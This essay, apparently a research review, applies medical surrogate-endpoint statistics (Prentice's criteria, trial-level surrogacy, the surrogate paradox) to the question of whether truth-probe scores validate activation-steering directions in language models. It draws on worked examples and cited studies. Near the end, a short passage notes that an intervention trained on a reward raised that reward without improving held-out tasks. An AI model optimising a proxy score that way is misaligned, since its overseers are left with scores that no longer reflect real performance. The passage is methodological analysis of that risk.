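PE is 1 when the surrogate captures the whole effect (β_S = 0) and 0 when it captures none of it (β_S = β). Freedman and his co-authors proposed accepting a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for PE was above, say, 0.5 or 0.75.

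In the eye trial, the logarithms of the two odds ratios are β = 0.66 and β_S = 0.36, so PE is 0.45. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.30 to 4.35, rules out almost nothing. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would still have been 0.22 to 0.75. PE is imprecise because β is in the denominator, and most trials estimate β poorly. Freedman and colleagues judged that β should be more than four standard errors from zero. Few trials achieve that, and one that does has already shown that its drug affects the true outcome.

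PE is also not really a proportion, because it exceeds 1 if adjusting for the surrogate reverses the sign of the treatment effect and is negative if adjusting makes the effect larger. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) reports a PE of 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer and −0.94 for one in schizophrenia. The paper also shows that PE depends on how widely the surrogate varies between patients, which a measure of surrogacy should not. If researchers halved the random variation in S without changing its correlation with T or the drug's effects, PE would double.

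### Individual-level and trial-level surrogacy

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two quantities. One is the association between S and T among patients on the same treatment. The other, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. In the eye trial, the association was strong and fairly precisely estimated, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. All 190 patients contribute evidence about the association, whereas the trial provides only one comparison of a treatment's effects on S and T.

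Researchers can learn more about the relation between effects by combining many trials. Molenberghs and colleagues write, for each patient in trial i,

S = μ_Si + α_i Z + ε_S

T = μ_Ti + β_i Z + ε_T

Here μ_Si and μ_Ti are the averages without the new treatment, α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β_i is its effect on the true outcome. The terms ε_S and ε_T are what is left over for the individual patient. Two measures follow:

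- The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T. It is high if patients who have a better surrogate than others on the same treatment in the same trial also have better outcomes.
- The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i between trials that α_i and μ_Si account for. It is high if we can predict how much a treatment improves the outcome from how much it improves the surrogate.

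Individual-level surrogacy helps a doctor judge how a patient is likely to fare, but replacing the true outcome in a trial requires trial-level surrogacy.

The two can differ greatly. For example, suppose researchers have run five trials of class A drugs and five of class B drugs. All the drugs lower a harmful marker in the blood, and in every trial patients with less of the marker live longer, so individual-level surrogacy is equally strong in both classes.

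| Fall in marker (points) | Deaths prevented per 1,000, class A | Deaths prevented per 1,000, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |

Both classes prevent eight deaths per 1,000 on average. For class A, the best-fitting line is

deaths prevented = 2 × (fall in marker) − 4

and it accounts for 94% of the variation between trials, so the trial-level R² is 0.94. For class B the R² is below 0.01. The class B drugs work, but the fall in the marker gives no indication of how well.

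Suppose a new class A drug lowers the marker by 8 points. The line predicts that it will prevent 12 deaths, with a 95% prediction interval from about 5 to 19. For a drug that lowers the marker by only 4 points, the line predicts 4 deaths prevented, but the interval runs from −3 to 11, so the drug might cause deaths. The interval excludes zero once the marker falls by about 5.2 points. This is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which we can confidently predict any benefit on the true outcome. Class B has no threshold, because the prediction interval includes zero however far the marker falls.

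The example also shows why one trial is not enough. In the trial with the smallest fall, the relative effect was 0.5, which would have led us to expect a fall of 8 points to prevent 4 deaths instead of 12. The example treats the effects in each trial as exact, but real trials only estimate them, and the extra uncertainty raises the threshold. The threshold also depends on the number of trials, so a high threshold may reflect a lack of trials as well as a poor surrogate.

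Molenberghs and colleagues applied the method to several diseases. In advanced ovarian cancer, progression-free survival had an individual-level R² of 0.89 and a trial-level R² of 0.94 as a surrogate for survival. Both values are high, but patients usually died within a few months of progression, so the surrogate would save little time. In the eye trial, which measured the number of letters patients could read, the individual-level R² was 0.48 and the trial-level R² was 0.69. Measurement error may have weakened the link between individual readings.

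The ovarian cancer analysis had data from only four trials, too few to fit a line with any confidence, so it treated each hospital in the two largest as a separate trial. All four trials compared the same two drug combinations. The R² of 0.94 therefore describes how results varied between places that gave the same treatments, and it is weaker evidence about a drug that works in another way. Applying the same method to hospitals from two advanced colorectal cancer trials gave a trial-level R² of only 0.57. The Institute for Progress describes the same surrogate as highly predictive in that disease, which is hard to reconcile with this result, though the low figure may reflect those two trials more than colorectal cancer in general.

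### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the true outcome worse, even though patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example, modelled on drugs for irregular heartbeat, in which the paradox occurs although the drug affects survival only by changing the heart's rhythm.

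Suppose that, out of every 1,000 patients, 300 are fragile. With a normal rhythm 98% of them survive, and without one they all die. The other 700 are robust, and 99% of them survive with a normal rhythm and 98% without. A normal rhythm therefore helps both kinds of patient. The drug, however, affects their rhythms differently:

| Patients | Normal rhythm, no drug | Normal rhythm, drug | Survive, no drug | Survive, drug |
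|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with a normal rhythm, but 49 more patients die. It corrects the rhythm of robust patients, nearly all of whom would have survived anyway, and disturbs the rhythm of some fragile patients who depended on a normal one. If doctors cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart, they see only the bottom row. If they multiplied the drug's average effect on rhythm (62 percentage points) by the average effect of a normal rhythm on survival (30 points), they would expect survival to rise by 19 points, but it falls by 5.

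Prentice's fourth criterion fails here too. Among patients without a normal rhythm, 97% of those who did not take the drug survived, compared with only 10% of those who did. The drug changed who was left with an abnormal rhythm, so most of the untreated patients in this comparison are robust and most of the treated ones are fragile. Their survival rates therefore differ even though the drug isn't poisoning anyone in this group. A failure of the fourth criterion is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the drug has a side effect.

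*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. With higher values of S and T being better, they are:

- In each treatment group, patients with higher S tend to have higher T.
- At every cutoff, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients have a value of S above it.
- Among patients with the same S, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

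The drug that moved patients out of the middle level fails the second condition, and the rhythm drug fails the third. The third condition is easier to meet than Prentice's fourth criterion because it allows the treatment to have extra benefits that the surrogate misses, but not extra harms. But a trial that measures only the surrogate can check only the second condition.

Yin and colleagues offer a test that can rule out harm from treatments that act only through the surrogate. It uses outcomes from an earlier control group, surrogate results from the new trial and an estimate of how much the surrogate itself affects the outcome. Harm is ruled out if that effect is large enough. For the rhythm drug, a normal rhythm would have to raise average survival by more than 37 percentage points, but it raises it by only 30. Showing that a surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome is therefore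 not enough to rule out harm.

When data are lacking, researchers can still ask three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* takes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? And might the people whose surrogate improves under treatment be different from the people who would benefit from that improvement? Answering these questions takes judgement, but asking the last one would have revealed the danger in the rhythm example.

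All of this concerns averages, which can hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a constructed example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never harms anyone, and Prentice's fourth criterion holds. The treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, yet 23.5% of people do worse with it than they would without it.

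### Why a surrogate is valid only in context

Under Prentice's definition, whether a measure is a valid surrogate depends on which treatments a trial compares. He wrote that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without lowering blood pressure. Smoking habits might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of education programmes to prevent the disease, but would be useless for testing a preventive drug, which doesn't work by changing smoking habits.

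Trial-level evidence has the same limit. Researchers estimate the relation between α and β from existing treatments and then apply it to a new one. In the worked example, the class A line provides no basis for predicting the effect of a class B drug, even though drugs in both classes lower the same marker.

Whether a surrogate is reliable also depends on the disease and its stage. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reviews cancer studies that used the two-level method. Survival without relapse was a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for stomach cancer, melanoma and colon cancer. In advanced disease, neither tumour shrinkage nor progression-free survival was an acceptable surrogate for most of the solid tumours studied.

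A surrogate may work for some patients in a trial and not for others. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that received accelerated approval in 2003 after tumours shrank in about 10.6% of patients. Later trials found no overall survival benefit, but Li and colleagues report much higher response rates and clear survival benefits in patients whose tumours had mutations in the EGFR gene. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because shrinkage may have been a reasonable guide to survival in all patients, with too few responding to change the average.

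Li and colleagues re-analysed an HIV trial to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on patients' risk came through its effect on CD4 count at 20 weeks. They found three groups of patients, separated mainly by initial CD4 count and previous treatment. The effect through CD4 count averaged −0.53 in one group and −0.03 and −0.06 in the others, on a logarithmic scale where negative numbers mean lower risk. They say the figures illustrate a pattern and are not exact. The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both CD4 count and the outcome, which randomising the treatment does not guarantee. If the pattern is real, CD4 count would be informative about this treatment in the first group and almost uninformative in the other two.

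Using a surrogate in a new population adds further uncertainty. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, tested this with a surrogate that ought to transfer easily. They used the change in kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. From three other trials, they tried to predict how well it would work in a trial of a very-low-protein diet in 255 people with advanced kidney disease. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so they calculated how much of the variation in individual treatment effects the surrogate would explain in the worst case consistent with the data.

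| Trial used to learn the relation | Worst-case share explained (standard error) | Predicted effect on two-year kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Low-protein diet, moderate kidney disease | 0.28 (0.18) | 2.3 |
| Dapagliflozin, kidney disease | 0.60 (0.27) | 1.2 |
| Aliskiren, type 2 diabetes | 0.00 (0.25) | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect directly from the target trial as 1.7, with a standard error of 0.7. So one source trial would have led researchers to rely on the surrogate and another to ignore it. Chance could explain much of the difference, because the standard errors are large. The method also adjusts only for age, sex and two baseline measures of kidney function, and assumes that patients who match on these would respond alike in both trials. This is a strong assumption because one trial tested a drug and the other a diet.

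Sometimes the new population lies partly outside the range of the old data. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) finds that antibody levels differed substantially across COVID-19 trials and did not completely overlap. Applying a relation learned in one trial to another then means extrapolating to antibody levels that nobody in the first trial had.

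### Where statisticians disagree

The criteria cover different properties, and statisticians disagree about which matters most. Molenberghs and colleagues consider the fourth criterion appealing but flawed, and instead measure how accurately treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome. Their approach gives a degree of surrogacy rather than a pass or fail, and it can use trials in which the treatment had no significant effect. However, it needs a lot of data, ideally individual patient records from many trials.

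Other statisticians start from causation. Frangakis and Rubin objected in 2002 that Prentice's criterion compares patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment, and these may be different kinds of people, as in the rhythm example. They proposed requiring that the treatment not affect outcomes in patients whose surrogate it would not change. Researchers cannot directly identify these patients, because they never see anyone both treated and untreated. Pearl and Bareinboim later gave examples of surrogates that fail this test but predict well, and others that pass it but are useless for prediction. The rhythm drug meets Lauritzen's stricter standard, that the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that neither the causal approach nor the one that compares effects across trials fully rules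 out the paradox.

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, question the purpose of validating a surrogate in completed trials. Those trials measured the true outcome, so researchers already know whether the surrogate paradox occurred. Like *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), they argue that meeting the conditions in one trial protects patients in the next only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same. They instead let that relation vary as much as it did between earlier trials, and estimate the probability that a new treatment is harmful despite improving the surrogate.

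They tried the method on a schizophrenia trial, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and a short symptom scale as the surrogate for a longer one. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for one psychiatrist, whose patients had improved more on the short scale but less on the long one, and 0.02 for another, whose patients had improved more on both. The ordering is right, but the standard errors are above 0.3, too large to distinguish the two estimates.

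Trial-level evidence is the most relevant when deciding whether a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a new trial, because it shows how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. This evidence is strongest when earlier trials covered similar treatments and patients and the new treatment's effect on the surrogate is well above the threshold. Prentice thought that researchers would usually need biological knowledge as well as data to defend a surrogate. If a treatment works in a new way, earlier trials offer little guidance, so researchers would have to rely mainly on biological knowledge or measure the true outcome.

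## What would these criteria demand of a probe direction?

Steering experiments have the same parts as drug trials, so each criterion for a surrogate endpoint has a counterpart for a probe. The probe score is the surrogate, and the true outcome is whether the model's answers are correct, or honest if honesty is the aim.

### Matching the parts

| Drug trial | Steering experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | One prompt |
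| Treatment | Adding a vector v at a chosen layer |
| Dose | Steering strength α |
| Control group | The same prompts with α set to zero |
| Surrogate endpoint | Probe score |
| True outcome | Correct or honest answers |
| One trial among many | One steering vector, tested on a set of prompts |
| Class of drugs | Vectors made by one recipe for one model and layer |

Prentice's criteria then make four demands:

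- Steering changes the probe score.
- Steering changes how often the model answers correctly.
- The probe score predicts which answers are correct.
- At the same probe score, the steered model is right as often as the unsteered one.

A high AUROC can show only that the score predicts correct answers, and it may not show even that, because researchers often measure AUROC on sentences they supply. The true outcome concerns answers the model has yet to write.

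The score would also need trial-level evidence from many steering vectors before it could replace the true outcome in a new experiment. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies what such evidence involves for a similar problem. Companies often test a change to an AI product, such as a reworded instruction, by having a language model grade sample answers. Schultzberg asks when better grades justify releasing the change without an experiment on real users. The answer depends on whether, across many comparable changes, the effect on grades predicted the effect on users. Schultzberg proves that this prediction can fail completely even when Prentice's fourth criterion holds exactly within every experiment, and that it can succeed when the criterion fails.

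Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline indicated what readers would get from the article. The ratings were precise, but changes in them accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. This weak relationship is unsurprising, because clear headlines need not attract clicks, but it could not have been detected from the precision of the ratings.

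For a probe, the equivalent evidence would be a list of steering vectors, each with its measured effect on the score and on the share of correct answers. The vectors have to be comparable, because pooling different kinds can create a misleading correlation. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of change where the grades predict nothing within either class, but the squared correlation is 0.81 when the classes are pooled.

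### Why a rising score is no evidence of benefit

A drug may or may not change a surrogate, so researchers learn something when it does. Steering changes the probe score by arithmetic, as it did in the two-number model:

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The last term does not contain h, so it is the same for every input. If v is the probe direction w itself, w·v is the sum of the squared weights, which is always positive. A researcher can therefore give any sentence any score by choosing α. With the scaling that Bajwa and Poesio use, a strength of 1 makes the average score of the steered examples match that of the natural ones by design. The rise in score is not evidence that the answers improved, and because it is the same for every prompt, it also can't show which ones did.

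A probe score that includes the added vector follows the steering whatever the direction represents, so a rise in that score does not confirm the direction's meaning. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports experiments that steered model agents toward target behaviours in a lottery game and in the ultimatum game, where one player accepts or rejects another's offer. Average probe scores followed the targets, and the paper concludes that the direction "captures genuine preference-related variation". The gap in scores between accepted and rejected offers is better evidence, because it persisted at every target and a constant shift cannot produce it. The gap shows that the probe can read the agents' choices, but it does not show that the direction controls them.

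Reading the score at a later layer is less circular, but layers only add to the hidden state, so αv is still present many layers later unless something cancels it. The score from a later probe with weights w′ automatically includes α(w′·v), along with the effect of any change that steering caused in the layers between. Researchers could subtract α(w′·v) and examine the remainder.

A cleaner check is to let the steered model finish its answer, then run the text through the unsteered model and score it there. That score depends only on the words, but it is still a surrogate, because a change of style could raise it without making the answer truer.

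Direct measurements of the output sometimes support a probe direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the open model OLMo along the direction of a probe that predicts whether a story's next event will be social. At a strength of 16, the average share of social events rose by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 22), and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. Steering along a random direction also lowered the share, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the increase. At a strength of 32, the share rose by 26 points, but 8 of the 100 stories became disruptively repetitive and 7 contained no events.

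*ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models drift from their usual manner in long coding sessions, steered Qwen 3 32B along the "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with the normal assistant persona. Stronger steering steadily moved the hidden states back toward the assistant's usual position on the axis, but a judge's rating of the visible behaviour did not recover. The correlation between position and rating was −0.80. The axis is not a trained probe, but the position along it plays the same role as a probe score.

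### A worked example

A constructed example shows how a useful probe can make a harmful steering direction. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The truth coordinate t reflects how well the state supports a true answer, and the style coordinate c reflects how much the text resembles a textbook. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because textbook-style text is usually true. The log-odds of a right answer are

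outcome = 2t − c

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of being right, and higher values mean a better chance. The minus sign means that, for a given t, more textbook style makes a right answer less likely, perhaps because the model repeats a stock phrase instead of answering the question. The probe has learned mostly style:

score = 0.28t + 0.96c

Without steering, the score is a good predictor:

- Variance of the score: 0.28² + 0.96² + 2(0.28)(0.96)(0.9) = 1.48
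- Variance of the outcome: 2² + 1² − 2(2)(1)(0.9) = 1.40
- Covariance: 2(0.28) − 0.96 + 0.9[2(0.96) − 0.28] = 1.08
- Correlation: 1.08 / √(1.48 × 1.40) = 0.75

The probe predicts well because high c usually comes with high t, which more than makes up for the harm that c does.

Steering by one unit along the probe adds 0.28 to t and 0.96 to c. The score rises by 0.28² + 0.96² = 1.0. The outcome changes by 2(0.28) − 0.96 = −0.40. Other directions give very different results:

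| One unit of steering along | Change in score | Change in log-odds | Chance of a right answer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (0.28, 0.96) | +1.00 | −0.40 | 40% |
| Style (0, 1) | +0.96 | −1.00 | 27% |
| Mean difference (0.69, 0.73) | +0.89 | +0.65 | 66% |
| Truth (1, 0) | +0.28 | +2.00 | 88% |

The most helpful of these directions raises the score the least. The mean difference in the table comes from a formula that Sadeghi and Becker give for a Fisher discriminant, a probe that adjusts the mean difference for the spread within each group. The mean difference includes more of t than the probe does, because examples with high c tend to have high t too.

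We can now check Prentice's fourth criterion. The slope of outcome on score is 1.08/1.48 = 0.73, so unsteered states with score s have average log-odds of 0.73s. A steered state with score s had a score of s − 1 before steering, when its average log-odds were 0.73(s − 1). Steering then subtracted 0.40. The steered average is therefore

0.73(s − 1) − 0.40 = 0.73s − 1.13

At every score, the average log-odds of a right answer are 1.13 lower for steered states than for unsteered ones, so the criterion fails. At a score of 1, for example, the average log-odds correspond to a 67% chance of a right answer without steering and 40% with it.

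On a graph of outcome against score, the steered and unsteered states have parallel lines 1.13 apart, whereas Prentice's criterion requires a single line. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses similar graphs to show that a surrogate can mislead even if every patient in each group lies exactly on that group's line. Making the probe more accurate on unsteered text would therefore not guarantee that steering along it helps.

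The proportion of the effect explained is

PE = [−0.40 − (−1.13)] / (−0.40) ≈ −1.8

It is negative because steering looks even more harmful after we adjust for the score. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* gives three conditions for ruling out the surrogate paradox. This example can meet two of them, since higher scores go with better outcomes and steering raises every score. It fails the third, which requires treated cases to do at least as well as untreated cases with the same surrogate value.

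The example also shows how individual-level and trial-level surrogacy can differ. Among unsteered states, the score accounts for 56% of the variation in the outcome. If a researcher steered by one unit in each possible direction, the change in score would account for only 3% of the variation in the change in outcome.

A probe with less weight on style would have done better. In this model, steering along a probe helps whenever its weight on c is less than twice its weight on t. A probe exactly at that limit has a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, close to the harmful probe's 0.75, so comparing the two correlations would give little warning.

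### Scoring states that steering has changed

Researchers train probes on unsteered states and then use them to score steered ones. Dean and colleagues analyse the same arrangement in medicine, where an AI model trained on untreated patients predicts outcomes for treated ones. For its predictions to hold, treated patients' measurements must fall within the range of the training data, and treatment must not change the relation between measurement and outcome. Researchers can check the first condition, but they need treated patients' outcomes to check the second.

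Their simulations show that a predictor's accuracy reveals little about that relation. The outcome depended on two hidden quantities, only one of which the treatment changed. The first predictor measured the changed quantity with noise and the other perfectly, while the second did the reverse. Both explained 51% of the variation in outcomes among untreated cases. The simulation's settings imply a true treatment effect of about 0.66, which the first predictor underestimated by 0.53 and the second by 0.01. The corresponding question for a truth probe is how well it measures whatever the steering changes, and its AUROC on unsteered text cannot show this.

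Steered states may also lie outside the range the probe was trained on. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports experiments on switching Llama and Qwen models from one task to another. Replacing one layer's state with the model's own state for the target task had almost no effect, and a steering vector of that natural size had almost none either. A much larger vector changed the answers. The experiments did not test truth directions, but if those behave similarly, the steering strengths that work may be those at which the probe's readings are least reliable.

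### Four routes to failure in a model

All four causal routes by which surrogates fail in medicine have plausible counterparts in a language model. The experiments below are only illustrations, because none was designed to tell the routes apart.

A probe may detect something that is not on the causal path. In the talk published by the Institute of Medicine, Fleming gave the example of prostate-specific antigen, which helps doctors diagnose cancer although it is not part of how the disease does harm. Similarly, a hidden state could contain information about whether an answer is right that later layers don't use when choosing words. The probe would still be useful for flagging doubtful answers, but steering along it would not correct them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results that partly fit this pattern. Its author tried seven ways of choosing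 a direction, including the probe's weights and a mean difference, and none consistently improved success on held-out questions. However, the tests were small, and steering did change the outputs, so the directions had some causal effect.

Steering may instead affect one cause of error and leave others untouched. A model can answer wrongly because it never learned a fact, because it reasoned badly, or because it repeats a popular mistake. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. For questions on which every attempt was wrong, they sorted the answers by how often the model repeated them in five further attempts. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model repeated its answer at most twice, but by only 2 to 5 points when it did so at least four times. On questions the model had sometimes answered correctly,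 steering rarely produced the right answer. The steering would have looked successful on a measure of expressed uncertainty, though most confident errors remained.

A helpful intervention may also bypass the probe, as interferon gamma bypassed the laboratory measure of bacterial killing. If a probe reads layer 15 and a researcher steers at layer 20, the probe's score for a given text cannot change, however much the answers improve. In the constructed example, steering along t helps most but barely raises the score, so a researcher who chose among directions by probe score would reject it.

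The remaining route is an unintended effect of steering. The probe direction in the constructed example has one, because its small push along t helps but its larger push along c does more harm. A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a steering vector could disturb many things the probe doesn't measure. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions only at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They caution that directions matched this way may still disrupt the task by different amounts.

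### Where the analogy breaks down

A researcher can test steering far more thoroughly than a doctor can test a drug, because the experiments cost little and are completely reversible. In an ordinary trial, nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, so researchers must estimate individual effects indirectly. For a tuberculosis trial, *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint* estimates how closely the effects on a laboratory test at week eight matched the effects on patients' outcomes. The estimates ranged from 0.03 at the 5th percentile to 0.22 at the 90th. A model can answer the same prompt with and without steering, so researchers can see which answers improved and which got worse. They need repeated runs only if the model chooses its words partly at random.

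Researchers can test hundreds of steering vectors, whereas the ovarian cancer analysis had four trials. Medicine uses surrogates in large part because survival takes years to observe. That reason doesn't apply to questions with known answers, because researchers can count how many the model gets right.

Steering also manipulates the surrogate itself, whereas a drug acts on the body and the biomarker records one of the results. Medical statisticians usually have to compare patients who have the same surrogate value, and *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* repeats Pearl's warning that this is not equivalent to controlling the surrogate experimentally. Steering does control the surrogate, but it can raise a probe score by the same amount in many ways, with different effects. In the constructed example, a rise of exactly 1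 lowers the log-odds by 0.40 if the researcher steers along the probe and by 1.04 along c, but raises them by 7.1 along t. Raising the probe score therefore has no single effect, and any evidence about its effect applies to a particular vector.

Other differences make steering harder to validate. A trial enrols patients with a defined disease, whereas users of a language model constantly bring new kinds of prompt. Developers also replace or retrain models, which may change both the directions and what later layers do with them. Schultzberg points out a related problem with relying on a surrogate. Once a company releases changes based on their grades alone, it stops measuring their effects on users, so the grades can stop predicting those effects without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends continuing to run experiments on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise be released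 without one.

The true outcome may also be unknown. Researchers can eventually count the deaths in a drug trial, but perhaps nobody can check a model's answer to a hard research question. This is why Burns and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need labels. Researchers can validate a direction on questions they can check, but they must then assume it works the same way on the others.

Using a second model as the judge adds errors of its own. In an example from Schultzberg, a change raises the true share of good answers by 2 percentage points, to 65%. The judge marks 90% of the old system's good answers as good but only 87% of the new system's, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Steering could easily cause the same problem if it changes the style of the answers as well as their content.

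### Optimisation pressure

Even a vector that helps at a low strength may stop helping at a higher one. This resembles Goodhart's law, which originally stated that a pattern in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this wording and distinguishes several ways in which optimising a metric too far becomes useless or harmful.

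*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a surrogate should be judged by whether improvements in it continue to match improvements in the target as optimisation pressure increases, rather than by correlation. The talk treats this as a causal question about feedback and takes as its model the Watt governor, a device on steam engines. When the engine runs too fast, the governor's spinning weights rise and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they fall and open the valve. The steam supply therefore keeps adjusting to match demand.

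A fixed steering vector has no such feedback, since nothing in h + αv depends on whether the answers are improving. The researcher has to provide it by trying different strengths and checking the results. The probe score alone isn't enough, because it rises linearly with α and so can't be used to tell when to stop. Suppose, to extend the constructed example, that steering along t also disrupts the model, which lowers the log-odds by 0.5α², for a net change of 2α − 0.5α². The benefit peaks at α = 2 and is gone by α = 4, though the score is still rising by 0.28 per unit of α.

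The talk's abstract presents a conceptual argument without measurements of AI systems, but the argument is consistent with the criteria for trial-level surrogacy. It also includes the caution that evidence from weak steering may not apply to strong steering. Correlation can still help researchers choose which directions to test.

Searching for the vector, layer and strength that produce the highest score optimizes that score harder than using one vector chosen in advance. Training an intervention on a reward raises the same concern. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven interventions, including a small add-on trained by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks the add-on did no better than a random direction of the same size. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the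 rising reward was not enough to establish one.

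## Is the direction that detects a property best also the one that changes behaviour best?

At least for truthfulness, the direction that detects the property best is usually not the one that changes behaviour best. When researchers tested both uses, an accurate probe's weights tended to steer less well than the mean difference or a direction close to it. The gap varies with the property, the model and the wording of the prompts, and in a few comparisons the probe's weights steer as well or better.

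### Early comparisons

*Inference-Time Intervention* compared four directions for steering the attention heads of LLaMA-7B and tuned the strength of each one separately. It also measured how far steering shifted the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

| Direction | Truthful and informative answers | KL divergence on web text |
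|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Moving along the probe's weights raises the probe's score more than moving the same distance in any other direction. Yet it improved the answers by only 4.3 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for the mean difference. The comparison is not quite fair, because the mean difference also disturbed the model more than four times as much. But the researchers had already searched for the best strength along the probe, so pushing harder would probably not have matched the mean difference's improvement.

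In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark had a model label statements as true or false while they altered a small set of hidden states that influenced its answer. Moving those states along the mean difference changed the answer more than moving them along the probe's weights or the Contrast-Consistent Search direction in seven of eight conditions, often by a wide margin. All three kinds of direction had classified the test statements, which were Spanish–English translations, about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict which would steer best.

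Marks and Tegmark also tried a direction learned from probable and improbable text instead of true and false statements. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones but steered surprisingly well, though less well than the truth directions. They suggest it steered well because the model assigned much higher probability to the true translations than to the false ones (the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95). Changing a model's verdict with a direction therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

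### Why the two directions separate

These experiments compared a few fixed directions at strengths that disturbed the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous family of directions with a probe at one end and the mean difference at the other:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Δμ is the mean difference. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each number in the hidden state varies, and how the numbers vary together, among examples with the same label. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is small, the formula adjusts the mean difference heavily for within-class variation, which gives a probe that separates the classes well. As λ grows, the adjustment fades and the direction approaches that of the mean difference.

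An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x and y. On average, x is one point higher for true sentences than for false ones, but it also rises with sentence length. y reflects only length and has the same average for true and false sentences. Among sentences with the same label, x and y each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference in means, Δμ, is then (1, 0), and the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9).

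| λ | Direction before rescaling | AUROC | Change in x per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The AUROCs assume that x and y follow normal distributions. A false sentence can have a high x because it is long, and y helps detect when this happens. The best probe therefore subtracts most of y, even though y alone carries no information about truth. But steering along this probe also lowers y, which makes the hidden state resemble that of a shorter sentence. If only x affects whether the model answers truthfully, the part of the push that lowers y does not make its answers more truthful.

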